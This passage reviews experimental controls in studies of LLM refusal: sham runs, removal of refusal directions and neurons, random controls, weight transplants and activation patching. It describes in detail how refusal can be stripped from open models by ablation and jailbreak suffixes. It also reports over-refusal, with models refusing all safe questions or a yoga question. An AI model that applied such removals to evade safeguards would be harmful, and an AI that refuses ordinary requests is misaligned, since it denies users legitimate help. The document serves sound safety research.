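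Zou and colleagues then checked whether the adapter changes activations as intended. They gave the models the beginning of a harmful answer and compared activations with and without the adapter, layer by layer. The activations changed little at layer 5, which is below the layers they had trained on. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations began to fall sharply while the model was still processing the supplied text. The activations often grew much larger too, although the loss didn't require this. When the researchers disguised one word of the supplied answer, Mistral's activations changed only after it had started generating text.

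These plots confirm that the adapter learned what the loss trained it to do. They cover only three supplied answers, all harmful, so they don't show how the activations move on harmless answers. They also don't show that the movement caused the drop in attack success. Testing that would require intervening on the activations.

None of these ablations is a sham run. A useful sham would apply the rerouting loss to a harmless subject, such as gardening, with the same steps and data volume. If that model also gave few harmful answers under attack, the protection would come from disrupting activations in general. The ablations do not rule this out, although the category results on Llama are evidence against it. The more obvious sham, training on the retain loss alone, would be uninformative because it would barely change the model. A LoRA adapter normally starts out changing nothing, so the retain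 loss is already zero.

### Ordinary and adversarial tuning of one base model

Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), an adversarial training method from the developers of HarmBench. The Mistral model trained with R2D2 had an average attack success rate of 31.7%, compared with 9.8% for the one with circuit breakers. But the two models had different training histories, so the comparison shows which finished model resisted attacks better and gives little evidence about their safety objectives.

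Lan and colleagues made a closer comparison by training two adapters on the same base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. Both runs used the same ordinary conversations, adapter size, learning rate, seed and 500-step schedule. The R2D2 run added a pool of 180 attack prompts, which the training procedure kept updating against the changing model. It also added two loss terms that pushed the model away from harmful completions and towards a fixed refusal.

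The ordinary run is nearly a sham control for R2D2. The difference is that the R2D2 run processed the attack prompts as well as the ordinary examples, so it had more data at each step. The table gives attack success on a fixed set of attack prompts and refusals of the safe questions in XSTest.

| Step | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, R2D2 | Over-refusal, ordinary | Over-refusal, R2D2 |
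|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.5% | 0% | 6.4% | 100% |
| 100 | 57.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 100% |
| 250 | 58.8% | 3.5% | 7.6% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 57.8% | 25.0% | 7.6% | 22.8% |

The adversarial objective produced the resistance to these fixed attacks, since ordinary tuning never brought attack success below 50%. At steps 50 and 100, however, the R2D2 model refused every safe question, and human raters found none of the step-50 model's replies to 60 harmless prompts even partly helpful. By step 500, they rated 87% of its replies at least partly helpful, but a quarter of the attacks succeeded. Lan and colleagues also generated new attacks against the step-500 model itself, and 61% of those from one method succeeded. They didn't repeat that test on the ordinary run, so the 33-point advantage at step 500 was measured only on the fixed attacks.

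The estimated effect of R2D2 depends heavily on when training stops. A developer who reported only step 50 could claim a 50-point effect without mentioning that the model was no longer useful. The runs therefore have to use the same number of steps, and the report has to state that number.

The ordinary run also shows that the adversarial objective was not needed to make the model refuse direct harmful requests. Its model refused them reliably by step 5, whereas the R2D2 model took until step 30. The conversations may have contained some refusals, or the base model may already have been inclined to refuse.

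The ordinary run also helps check explanations based on activations. By step 500, the activation directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts had turned, relative to an early checkpoint, by up to 43 degrees in the R2D2 model and up to 53 degrees in the ordinary run, whose model was much easier to attack. Without this control, the change in R2D2 might have looked like the source of its robustness. Lan and colleagues used only one base model and one seed, so the exact angles may not generalise, but large changes in activations can evidently occur without a safety objective.

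### Three post-training methods on three base models

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the training method matters when the safety data stay roughly the same. They tuned base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen in three ways. The first was supervised tuning on 16,000 harmless examples and 4,000 from the safety dataset BeaverTails. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third used ORPO, a preference method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

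Each cell below gives attack success on StrongREJECT, then refusals of XSTest's safe questions. StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests, which the researchers presented plainly and in six jailbreak formats.

| Base model | Before tuning | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5% / 6.0% | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1% / 0.4% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
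| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% / 17.2% | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

For Llama, supervised tuning cut attack success by 31 points but raised over-refusal by 54. On WildJailbreak, a separate set of adversarial prompts, it cut attack success by only 8 points. Much of its apparent safety could therefore come from refusing more prompts of every kind. Adding reasoning gave better results on StrongREJECT and XSTest in all three models, most strikingly in Gemma, where over-refusal was only 0.8%. Over-refusals were counted by matching phrases, which may miss some refusals that follow a passage of reasoning.

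The comparison between the two supervised versions is the best controlled, though adding reasoning also makes each example longer. ORPO needed paired answers, and its dataset contained 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, so its lower attack success could come from the preference objective, the different data or both.

Nguyen and colleagues used safety data in all three methods and didn't train a model on the harmless examples alone, so their results can't separate the effect of the 4,000 safety examples from the effect of learning to chat. Learning to chat could matter a good deal, since An and colleagues' Gemma model already refused about a third of harmful requests after tuning on ordinary examples from Alpaca, the same dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used for their harmless examples.

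The refusal directions from supervised tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. This held for all three base models, so it is good evidence that the form of training affects how a model represents refusal. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the safety data, because learning to chat may also have changed the directions.

### When two kinds of refusal training interact

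Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of refusal under controlled conditions. They tuned released chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on knowledge refusals alone, on safety refusals alone, on one and then the other in each order, and on the two mixed together. The safety method was also meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests.

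The Gemma results show how hard it can be to divide credit between training steps. The table gives Gemma's refusal rate on safe prompts from XSTest.

| Training added to Gemma-2-9B chat | Refusals of safe prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | |
| Knowledge refusals only | 68.6% | −14.2 points |
| Safety refusals only | 79.6% | −3.2 points |
| Knowledge, then safety | 32.4% | −50.4 points |
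| Safety, then knowledge | 84.2% | +1.4 points |
| Both mixed together | 35.8% | −47.0 points |

The starting rate is far above the 3% average that Kissane and colleagues found for chat models on plainer harmless requests, so the differences between rows are probably more useful than the rates themselves. Used alone, the two kinds of training lowered over-refusal by 14.2 and 3.2 points. If their effects added up, using both would have lowered it by about 17 points. Training on knowledge first and safety second lowered it by 50 points, while the reverse order slightly raised it.

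The effect of safety tuning on Gemma's over-refusal depends on when it is applied. It lowers the rate by 3 points when added to the original chat model and by 36 points when added after knowledge tuning. A developer can measure either difference, but each figure applies only to that point in the training sequence. Sequential training also involves an extra stage, so a strict test would give the single-method models a second, sham stage.

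Safety tuning alone also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71% to 57%. If harmful answers also fell, some of that drop could come from lost capability, which is one explanation a sham run would help test.

Son and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism, using 213 sets of matched prompts. For each of the two kinds of refusal, they measured how activations differed between prompts that call for refusal and similar prompts that don't. At the layer where the two differences agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.71 and 0.79 in the original chat models and between 0.70 and 0.75 after controlled tuning. The overlap existed before the controlled tuning, so it must have come from pre-training or the developers' own post-training.

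## Removing the component and measuring what is lost

Removing the component requires only the finished model, whereas a sham run requires suitable training data and enough computing power to train the model again. The researcher switches the component off, repeats the same prompts and counts how many refusals disappear. A large loss is evidence that the refusals depended on the component, but a small loss is ambiguous because other parts of a network sometimes take over the missing component's role. Researchers call this self-repair.

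### Adapters, directions and neurons

An adapter is the easiest component to remove. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, *BA*, to a fixed weight matrix *W*, so a layer computes (*W* + *BA*)*x* instead of *Wx*. Unloading the adapter sets *BA* to zero and restores the exact model from before the adapter's training.

Yu and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA safety adapters, among other methods, and tested the models with and without them. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an adapter trained with supervised tuning cut attack success on HarmBench from 34.0% to 0.6%, but raised refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 5.2% to 28.4%. Removing this adapter would therefore raise attack success by 33 points and reduce over-refusal by 23 points. *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) describes a safety adapter that rejected normal prompts when trained without one of its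 datasets, a fault that a test on harmful prompts alone would miss.

The result also applies only to the particular adapter tested. In *Command-V* (2025), attacks on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct succeeded 31.3% of the time without a refusal adapter, 12.2% with it, and 5.65% with a checkpoint saved earlier in the same training run. Removing the adapter would raise the attack success rate by 19 or 26 percentage points, depending on which checkpoint the developer deployed.

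Safety tuning of a model's own weights has no off switch. Researchers instead look for something inside the network that carries refusals, and remove that. One option is a direction in activation space. While the model runs, they subtract the part of each activation that lies along it:

```
x' = x − r̂ (r̂ᵀ x)
```

Here *x* is the activation at one layer and token, and *r̂* is the direction, scaled to length 1. The product *r̂*ᵀ*x* is the amount of *x* that lies along *r̂*. If *x* is (3, 4) and *r̂* is (1, 0), that amount is 3, and removing it leaves (0, 4). The removal doesn't change the weights, so the original behaviour returns when the measurement ends.

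Another option is to set the outputs of chosen units to zero. These may be MLP neurons, which process each token separately, or attention heads, which move information between tokens. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that removing the heads that contributed most to refusal significantly raised attack success. Some of those heads also contributed to hallucination, the invention of false facts, so they were not used only for refusal.

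Removing a direction or a set of neurons tests a different claim from unloading an adapter that a developer trained for safety. The direction or neurons are part of how the model refuses, and both pre-training and safety tuning may have shaped them.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known removal experiment in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then projected it out while the model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

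Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals in models that had refused nearly all the requests. On Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that the guard model Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for such a large drop in refusals. When Arditi and colleagues removed the component, language-modelling loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 2.348 to 2.362 on the Pile, a large text collection. When they instead subtracted a fixed vector from the activations at a single layer, refusals fell to the same 1%, but the loss rose to 2.469, nearly nine times the increase. The refusal count alone would not have distinguished the two interventions. Removing the component barely changed most capability scores, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common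 misconceptions, fell by 1 to 6 points in all 13 models. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where safety training may affect a model's answer.

The altered Llama-3 8B still repeated a standard refusal sentence when asked, which suggests that removal did not work by preventing the models from producing stock phrases such as "I cannot".

The reverse experiment gave evidence that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal. Adding it to activations on 100 ordinary requests made the models refuse those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

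Arditi and colleagues tested a jailbreak on Qwen 1.8B. When they appended a meaningless string that makes the model comply with harmful requests, its activations along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless requests. A random string of the same length had little effect. They studied only one model and one such string, so this is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), Llama-2 70B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 62.9% of HarmBench requests. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it did so for only 4.4%. A developer who tested only with the default prompt might conclude that the direction hardly mattered. Qwen models behaved much the same with either their own system prompt or Llama-2's,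 so the wording of the guidelines doesn't fully explain the difference.

The 94-point loss on Llama-3 8B shows that its refusals depended on this direction, but not how many of them came from safety tuning. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts activate the same direction in base models, and Kissane and colleagues nearly eliminated the refusals of two base models by cancelling it. Removing the direction from a chat model therefore probably removes refusals learned in pre-training as well as those added later.

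In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing a single direction from Qwen2.5-7B raised attack success from 0.01 to 0.65, and removing five directions found by another method raised it to 0.96, so one direction evidently did not carry all of that model's refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, in models that write out their reasoning before answering, directions estimated at the end of the prompt differed greatly from those estimated within the reasoning. Removing a direction also generally lowered these models' scores on harmless mathematics and science problems, so it was less selective than Arditi and colleagues' results suggest.

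### Lost refusals and harmful answers

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activations differed most. They removed those neurons by setting them to zero in eight instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. On JailbreakBench, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 90% to 34%.

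They also had a model judge score the answers on the StrongREJECT rubric, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The results looked very different on this measure.

| Average over four models | Refusal rate, before → after | Rise in rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 87.5% → 33.3% | 6% |
| Qwen | 87.0% → 20.0% | 31% |

It isn't clear whether the rises are in points or relative to the starting score. If they are in points, the Llama score would have risen by about 54 points had every lost refusal become a fully harmful answer. In that case, most of those refusals must have become something milder, such as a vague answer, a change of subject or harmless general information.

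Arditi and colleagues describe answers on which a refusal count and a harm rating disagree. One altered model, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it isn't. Another, asked for a bomb tutorial, wrote what was in effect a bath bomb recipe. Neither answer contained a refusal phrase, and the guard model rated both safe. A third model opened with a standard refusal and then gave harmful advice anyway. On Llama-3 8B the two measures changed by similar amounts, with refusals falling 94 points and unsafe answers rising 82 points, but the neuron results show that the changes can differ widely.

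A safety case usually needs the number of harmful answers added when a component is removed. If removing it loses 56 refusals in 100 and adds 6 harmful answers, the component strongly affects how the model words its replies but does much less to prevent harm.

The neuron study's exact numbers are uncertain for other reasons too. Herring and colleagues also selected neurons using only 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts. Removing those neurons cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 89% to 5%, a much larger fall than with neurons selected from 200 prompts. The starting refusal rates also differed between the two experiments. Llama-3.2-1B started at 43% in one and 90% in the other. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to the smaller selection set, but the starting rate is that of the unmodified model, so the choice of neurons can't affect it. Something else in the set-up must have changed.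 They also report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons.

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) argues, from tests on seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models, that intervening on one neuron can be enough to stop refusals. The model need not compute whether to refuse in that neuron, because the intervention could have the same effect if the neuron only transmits a result computed elsewhere.

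### Matched random removals

Removing any part of a network may disturb the model, which may make it refuse less. A matched random control measures this effect by removing a randomly chosen part of the same size.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured how strongly Qwen3-4B favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a helpful answer. Removing 50 selected neurons reduced this gap by 64%, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers, as a control, changed it by 0.2%. A gap 64% smaller can still favour refusing, so this result doesn't show how many refusals were lost. The researchers generated no text with the random neurons removed, because they thought such a small change was very unlikely to alter the model's behaviour.

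When the removed component is a direction, the usual control is to project out a random direction instead. *Centered Ablation* (2026) found that this left attack success unchanged in three models. In the experiments on multiple refusal directions, removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B, but in the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, removing random directions raised attack success from 0.22 to 0.45.

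A random direction is a lenient control. In a space with *d* dimensions, it carries on average only 1/*d* of an activation's squared length. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of about 8 billion parameters, removing it changes almost nothing. The refusal direction is likely to carry much more, because researchers estimate it from a large difference between groups of prompts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of political refusals, used a stricter design that also removed directions for sentiment and formality, which the model represents but which have no obvious connection with refusal.

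Yu and colleagues ran a matched random control in SafeEvo, their study of how refusal mechanisms develop during alignment, and it complicates their main result. They looked for a "refusal circuit", a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals without the other MLP neurons. They gave every neuron an on/off switch, froze the weights, and adjusted the switches to reduce a combined loss:

```
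loss =  error in producing refusals, using only the circuit
      + error in producing harmful answers, using everything else
      + a penalty for a large circuit
```

The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons. The researchers set the circuit neurons to zero and tested the models on 159 HarmBench requests. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each weight matrix.

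| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal rate | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| | Attack success | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal rate | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| | Attack success | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Refusal rate | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% |
| | Attack success | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

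On Qwen, removing the circuit reduced refusals by 60 points, but removing random neurons reduced them by 38. The random removal reproduced 64% of the fall in refusals and 56% of the rise in attack success. Only the remaining 22 points of lost refusals can be credited to the choice of neurons. The evidence that this choice matters is stronger on Mistral, where the random removal slightly increased refusals. On Llama, the random removal reduced refusals by 18 points but raised attack success by less than one point, so refusals again disappeared without harmful answers replacing them.

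Each random result comes from a single draw. The standard way to compare a targeted removal with *n* random ones is to calculate

```
p = (1 + number of random removals with at least as large an effect) / (1 + n)
```

With one random removal, *p* can't be lower than 1/2, and reaching 1/20 takes at least 19 random removals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) shows the danger of relying on one draw. Kwon added directions to a jailbroken model's activations to see which would restore refusals. The direction associated with harm restored 48%. Twenty-four random directions of matched size restored 14% on average, but individual ones ranged from 0% to 60%, so a single random control could have restored more refusals than the harm direction.

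Even many random draws wouldn't control for the way Yu and colleagues found the circuit. The second term of their loss favours circuits whose removal leads to harmful answers. A search over so many neurons might find a set whose removal makes the model more likely to comply, even if the model doesn't normally use that set to refuse. Herring and colleagues selected neurons in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by their activations alone, and removing them lowered refusals only from 20% to 16%. The two studies used different prompts, scoring methods and numbers of neurons, so the contrast is only suggestive. A better test would be to search for the circuit without the second term, then check whether removing that circuit still caused compliance.

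### What the refusal circuit can and can't do

Yu and colleagues also switched off every MLP neuron outside the circuit. All three models then refused 100% of harmful requests from BeaverTails. The paper reports this test only for harmful requests, and the search for the circuit used no harmless ones, so it did not penalise circuits that refuse everything. The result is evidence that the circuit can produce refusals, but it doesn't show whether the circuit can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

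The main text also misidentifies the Mistral model. It describes all three models as pre-trained only and labels this one Mistral-7B-v0.1, but the appendix lists the model in the ablation experiment as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, with the same ablation figures. The Mistral result is therefore evidence about an instruction-tuned model. The study's 16% refusal rate for base Mistral, cited earlier, probably comes from the instruction-tuned version too.

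When Yu and colleagues independently repeated the search on the same checkpoint, they found different circuits. The average overlap was 0.26, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either, so two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their neurons. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly. But removing one circuit nearly eliminated refusals, even though it should leave more than half of another in place. The shared neurons may be essential, or the removal may disrupt whatever is left. A developer who finds one such circuit shouldn't assume that it is the only part of the model responsible for refusing.

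A training experiment gives better evidence that the choice of neurons matters. Yu and colleagues applied safety tuning only to a circuit, or only to an equal number of random neurons, with four seeds each. Llama's attack success on HarmBench fell from 50.3% to an average of 5.5% with the circuit and 20.3% with random neurons. Tuning the circuit also worked better in the other two models. But tuning random neurons achieved between 63% and 79% of the circuit's reduction, so most of the benefit didn't depend on finding the circuit. The experiment also tests where safety training works best, not what an already trained model needs in order to refuse.

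### Gibberish and deflection

A model that stops producing sensible text usually stops producing refusal phrases too. Herring and colleagues compared their neuron removal with a steering method that shifts all the activations in a layer. At full strength, steering reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 58% to 0%, but more than half of the short word sequences in the model's output were repeats. With the neurons removed instead, the refusal rate was 26% and only about 2% of the sequences were repeats.

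The error can also go the other way. Under the same steering, Qwen2.5-72B's measured refusal rate rose from 66% to 98% because the keyword classifier counted degenerate text as refusals. A harm judge will probably rate such text as safe, so using one doesn't solve the problem.

A check for repetition misses nonsensical text that doesn't repeat itself. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) therefore measured how improbable each answer was under the original model, and counted a refusal as coherent only if this figure was below a fixed limit. The same measure can separate coherent compliance from noise.

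Deflection is harder to catch because the text is perfectly fluent. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* includes a test on requests for the model's system prompt or other information about itself. The researchers removed 250 features associated with this kind of request, and refusals counted by phrase fell from 100% to 35%. A model judge gave a different account:

| Judge's label | Before removal | After removal |
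|---|---|---|
| Formal refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

Of the 65 points apparently lost, 55 were still refusals or deflections. A separate score for how far the model complied rose by only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the confidence interval for that increase included zero. The study had passed its random control, since removing random features left refusals at their original level, but the phrase count was still misleading. A random control tests whether the choice of features matters, and can't show what the model wrote in place of the lost refusals.

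*Centered Ablation* describes a similar result in Gemma-2-9B, where the intervention removed the usual opening of a refusal but the model still deflected. This seems common. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the refusal and harm scores disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. In 92% of the disagreements, the answer contained no explicit refusal but the guard model rated it safe.

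### Controls for a removal result

Before removing a component, researchers need to check that the intact model refuses often enough for a drop to be measurable. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* excluded Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 because it refused only 16% to 18% of AdvBench requests when intact. Researchers should also run the procedure with nothing removed. Yu and colleagues did this with an empty mask and got exactly the original outputs, which rules out the software as a cause of the change seen after removal.

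The intact and altered models must match in every other respect, including conversation format and weight storage. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), whose title uses the popular name for removing refusals from open models, reports two failures to match them. The researchers had compressed the weights differently in one case and used an outdated conversation format in the other. Both errors produced differences that looked publishable until the researchers traced the cause.

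Each random removal should take out the same number of units from the same layer as the targeted removal and, where possible, change the activations by the same amount. There should be enough random removals to show how much their effects vary. The prompts used to choose the component must be separate from those used to test it, since a component chosen for its effect on certain prompts will tend to show a larger effect on those prompts than on others.

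Running the same removal on a model without safety training helps show whether the effect depends on that training. Kwon studied an attack that writes the opening words of the model's answer. Preventing the early part of the answer from attending to those words raised refusals by 21 points. In a base model, the same cut also reduced harmful continuations, from 64% to 25%, while an equal cut elsewhere left them at 64%. The attack therefore seems to work mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, which doesn't depend on safety training, rather than by suppressing a safety mechanism.

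Behaviour on harmless tasks also needs measuring, and not only for over-refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* gave Gemma and Qwen models identical evidence about financial markets. The versions with refusals removed bet on a rise 7 to 12 percentage points more often than the originals, although nothing in the task called for a refusal. Standard capability tests could easily miss this change.

Finally, someone has to read a sample of the answers and sort them into at least four categories: refusals, deflections, harmful answers and incoherent text. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) had two people label the same 200 answers from 20 systems as refusals or non-refusals. They agreed on 195, and the researchers used the labels to choose a model judge for the larger test. People would probably agree less often with four categories, particularly on whether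 a response is a deflection or a partial answer.

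## Adding the component to a model that lacks it

To test sufficiency, a researcher puts the component into a model that answers harmful requests and measures whether the model starts refusing them. The researcher can copy weights from a safety-tuned model, or copy its activations while both models process the same prompt. A developer who wants to reuse a component in another model needs this kind of evidence.

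### How refusing everything can pass the test

Suppose a model refuses 5 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 harmless ones, and a researcher tries two components in it.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Rise in harmful minus rise in harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 | 2 | |
| With component A | 90 | 4 | 83 |
| With component B | 100 | 100 | −3 |

A test that uses only harmful prompts ranks B above A, even though B also makes the model refuse to give a soup recipe. B might detect nothing and simply make every answer open with an apology. In a real example of this problem, one model declined a question about yoga after Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction.

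The selective gain, in the last column, is near zero for B, which means that B raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by about the same amount. But the selective gain gives both kinds of prompt equal weight, and most real traffic is harmless. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, adding component A makes the model refuse 8 or 9 more of them, but also wrongly refuse about 200 more harmless ones.

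### Transplanting weights

*Localizing Safety Alignment* copied weights from a safety-tuned donor model into a recipient with the same architecture. The first donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, tuned on about 15,000 safety examples, and its recipient was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The second donor was saferlhf_ultra_sft, and its recipient was Llama-3.1-8B.

For each benchmark, the researchers kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered. They replaced one group of the recipient's weights with the donor's, ran the prompts again, and read every answer to count explicit refusals. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest pair harmful requests with similar harmless ones, which also let the researchers check for over-refusal.

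| Donor and weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Harmless TwinPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, attention | 5/30 | 2/30 | 10/30 | 0/30 |
| RealSafe, MLP | 19/30 | 17/30 | 27/30 | 11/30 |
| RealSafe, first half of layers | 8/30 | 11/30 | 10/30 | 1/30 |
| RealSafe, second half of layers | 9/30 | 11/30 | 18/30 | 1/30 |
| Llama, attention | 5/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/5 |
| Llama, MLP | 21/30 | 4/30 | 17/30 | 0/5 |

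The MLP weights restored more refusals than the attention weights in all six comparisons. Small samples don't explain the gap, because it persisted when the researchers repeated the RealSafe test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The MLP transplant produced 61 refusals on the harmful prompts and 33 on the harmless ones, while the attention transplant produced 8 and 2.

The MLP weights carried more refusal in total than the attention weights, but this might be because the MLP transplant was larger. In this Qwen architecture, MLP weights outnumber attention weights by about seven to one, so the MLP weights of four layers are about as large a transplant as the attention weights of all 28. The researchers also copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers. In the larger test, single blocks produced between 4 and 13 refusals of harmful prompts, compared with 8 for all the attention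 weights. For its size, the attention transplant did about as well as the MLP weights.

In the larger test, copying the second half of the network, attention and MLP together, was more selective than copying the MLP weights. It produced 44 refusals of harmful prompts and 7 of harmless ones. Its selective gain was 37 points, compared with 28 for the MLP transplant.

### What the choice of prompts hides

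The researchers kept only prompts that the donor refused and the recipient did not, so a result of 27 out of 30 is the share of that difference that the transplant restored. Suppose a recipient refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests, and its donor refuses the same 50 and 30 more. Only those 30 enter the test. Restoring 27 of them gives a 90% success rate on the test but accounts for about a third of the donor's 80 refusals. The transplant might also disrupt some of the 50 refusals that the recipient already made, which the test would miss because it excludes those prompts.

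The filter also changes what the over-refusal figures mean. The harmless prompts were ones that the donor wrongly refused, so 11 out of 30 means that the MLP transplant transferred 37% of the donor's mistakes on TwinPrompt, not that the resulting model refuses 37% of ordinary requests. For the Llama pair, only five harmless TwinPrompt requests passed the filter, so a model that over-refused 45% of such requests would still have about a one in twenty chance of refusing none of them.

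Some of the smaller counts, including those for attention weights, could also be partly due to luck, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness. A recipient that refuses a certain prompt 30% of the time has a 70% chance of answering it in the first run, and the prompt could then enter the test. On the next run, the recipient would have a 30% chance of refusing even with nothing transplanted. Running the unmodified recipient twice would measure this effect, but the study reports no such control.

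The Llama pair has a more basic weakness. The paper describes the donor as a fine-tuned version of the instruction-tuned release of Llama-3.1-8B, but lists plain Llama-3.1-8B as the recipient. If these descriptions are right, the donor's weights also contain Meta's instruction and safety tuning, so the transplant can't isolate the effect of the later safety data. The instruction-tuned release would have been a better recipient. The RealSafe pair seems better matched, since its recipient was already a tuned reasoning model.

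### Adding blocks one at a time

The researchers then used greedy selection to look for the best combination of MLP blocks. Starting with the recipient, they tried adding each four-layer block, kept the one that added the most refusals, and repeated this with the remaining blocks. When blocks tied, they chose the one that produced more safe answers other than refusals.

The block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which the researchers take as evidence that refusal is concentrated there. The agreement is weaker than it sounds because, on SGXSTest, every Llama block scored zero on its own and five of the seven RealSafe blocks tied at three refusals. The block led more clearly in the larger RealSafe test, with 13 refusals against 11 for the runner-up.

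Adding more of the donor sometimes lowered refusal. On TwinPrompt, the RealSafe count rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. That fall of five in 30 could well be chance. Greedy selection favours lucky counts, which inflates the peak, and in the larger test the last block lowered the count only from 64 to 61. The study's over-refusal results also give an idea of how much the counts vary by chance. The researchers added the seven RealSafe blocks in three different orders and tested each on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Once all seven blocks are in place, the order makes no difference to the model, yet the three counts were 3, 3 and 6.

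The TwinPrompt results are better evidence that the blocks depend on one another. The eight Llama blocks produced 3 refusals in total when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. The last block added in the greedy search raised the count from 12 to 21, although it had produced none on its own. A part can therefore fail a sufficiency test and still matter a lot in the donor.

### Patching activations between models

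Activation patching replaces a model's internal state at one place with the state from another run. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher records an activation while a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", then inserts it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the activation was sufficient to produce "Paris" in that context.

The researcher compares models by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the donor model. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses this set-up to test whether part of a specialised model can restore that model's behaviour in the base model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swapped one layer's activations at a time between base and preference-tuned models and measured the change in how strongly the recipient favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one.

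```
1. Run the donor on the prompt and record its activations at layer L.
2. Run the recipient on the same prompt.
3. At layer L, replace the recipient's activations with the donor's.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish the answer.
```

Unlike copied weights, copied activations contain the results of all the donor's earlier layers. If the donor's computation up to layer *L* already determines that it will refuse, a patch at *L* transfers that result to the recipient. A full patch at the last layer will make almost any recipient refuse whenever the donor does, so its success is little evidence of where refusal arises. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* patched models whose refusal had been trained away. It used the last-layer result as a ceiling and looked for the earliest layer at which patching recovered at least half of it.

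That study also used two controls. A no-op patch puts a model's own activations back where they came from, which should leave the output unchanged. A foreign-prompt control inserts the donor's activations from an unrelated harmless prompt. If the recipient still refuses, the cause is probably the disturbance rather than information about the harmful request. In that study, the foreign-prompt control left refusal close to its unpatched level. Kwon, by contrast, found that full patches and patches from harmless prompts both raised refusal to 100%, and attributed the effect to general disruption.

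When a patch covers only some attention heads, it should also have a larger effect than patching the same number of random heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of rule-following, required this and used a second control that kept the donor's rule but changed its tokens. The donor and recipient also need identical input tokens, so a base model and its chat version must use the same prompt format.

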